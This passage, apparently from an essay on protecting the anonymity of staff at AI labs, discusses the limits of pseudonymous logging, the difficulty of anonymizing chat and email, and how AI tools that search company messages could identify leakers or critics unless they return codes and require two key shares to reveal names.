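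**Raw copies are harder to deal with.** A document server has to know who a user is before it can open a file for them, so the name exists somewhere before a code replaces it. Flegel and colleagues conceded that administrators with the highest privileges could change the coding software or read its keys from memory, and that the technology of 2009 couldn't prevent this. They argued that few people have such privileges, so a company can supervise them by other means. A lab could hire an outside firm to run the coding step, but the firm's staff would then be able to see the names. Pseudonymous logging therefore reduces the number of people who can identify an author from everyone with access to the logs to a handful of administrators. A lab also can't code the permissions list for a restricted document, because the list has to state who may open it, and the list alone can narrow the search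 considerably.

Chat and email pose a different problem because the messages themselves contain names. Replacing the sender's name with K-207 does little to anonymize a message that begins "Hi Priya" and ends "Tom". Software can remove names, but it will miss nicknames and references like "your talk on Thursday", and some authors can be recognized by their style anyway. It is safer to treat any search of message text as a request for a name and require two shares for it. This would slow legitimate leak inquiries and give the key holders far more requests to read.

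An AI tool that searches company messages bypasses these protections if it uses the original messages, where names are not coded. The leak-tracing version of ChatGPT that The Decoder described could still list who had access to leaked material even if OpenAI coded every name in its access logs. A lab could make such a tool return codes instead of names, record each query, and require two shares to reveal the names. The main drawbacks would be some engineering work and slower investigations.

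The assistants that ordinary staff use are harder to restrict, because an engineer who needs help may have good reason to ask "who here knows about this test?" An executive could ask the same question to find a critic, and neither counsel nor the outside party would know. Limiting the assistant to material that the person asking can already open takes little effort and stops most employees from searching for critics this way, but executives can usually open a great deal.
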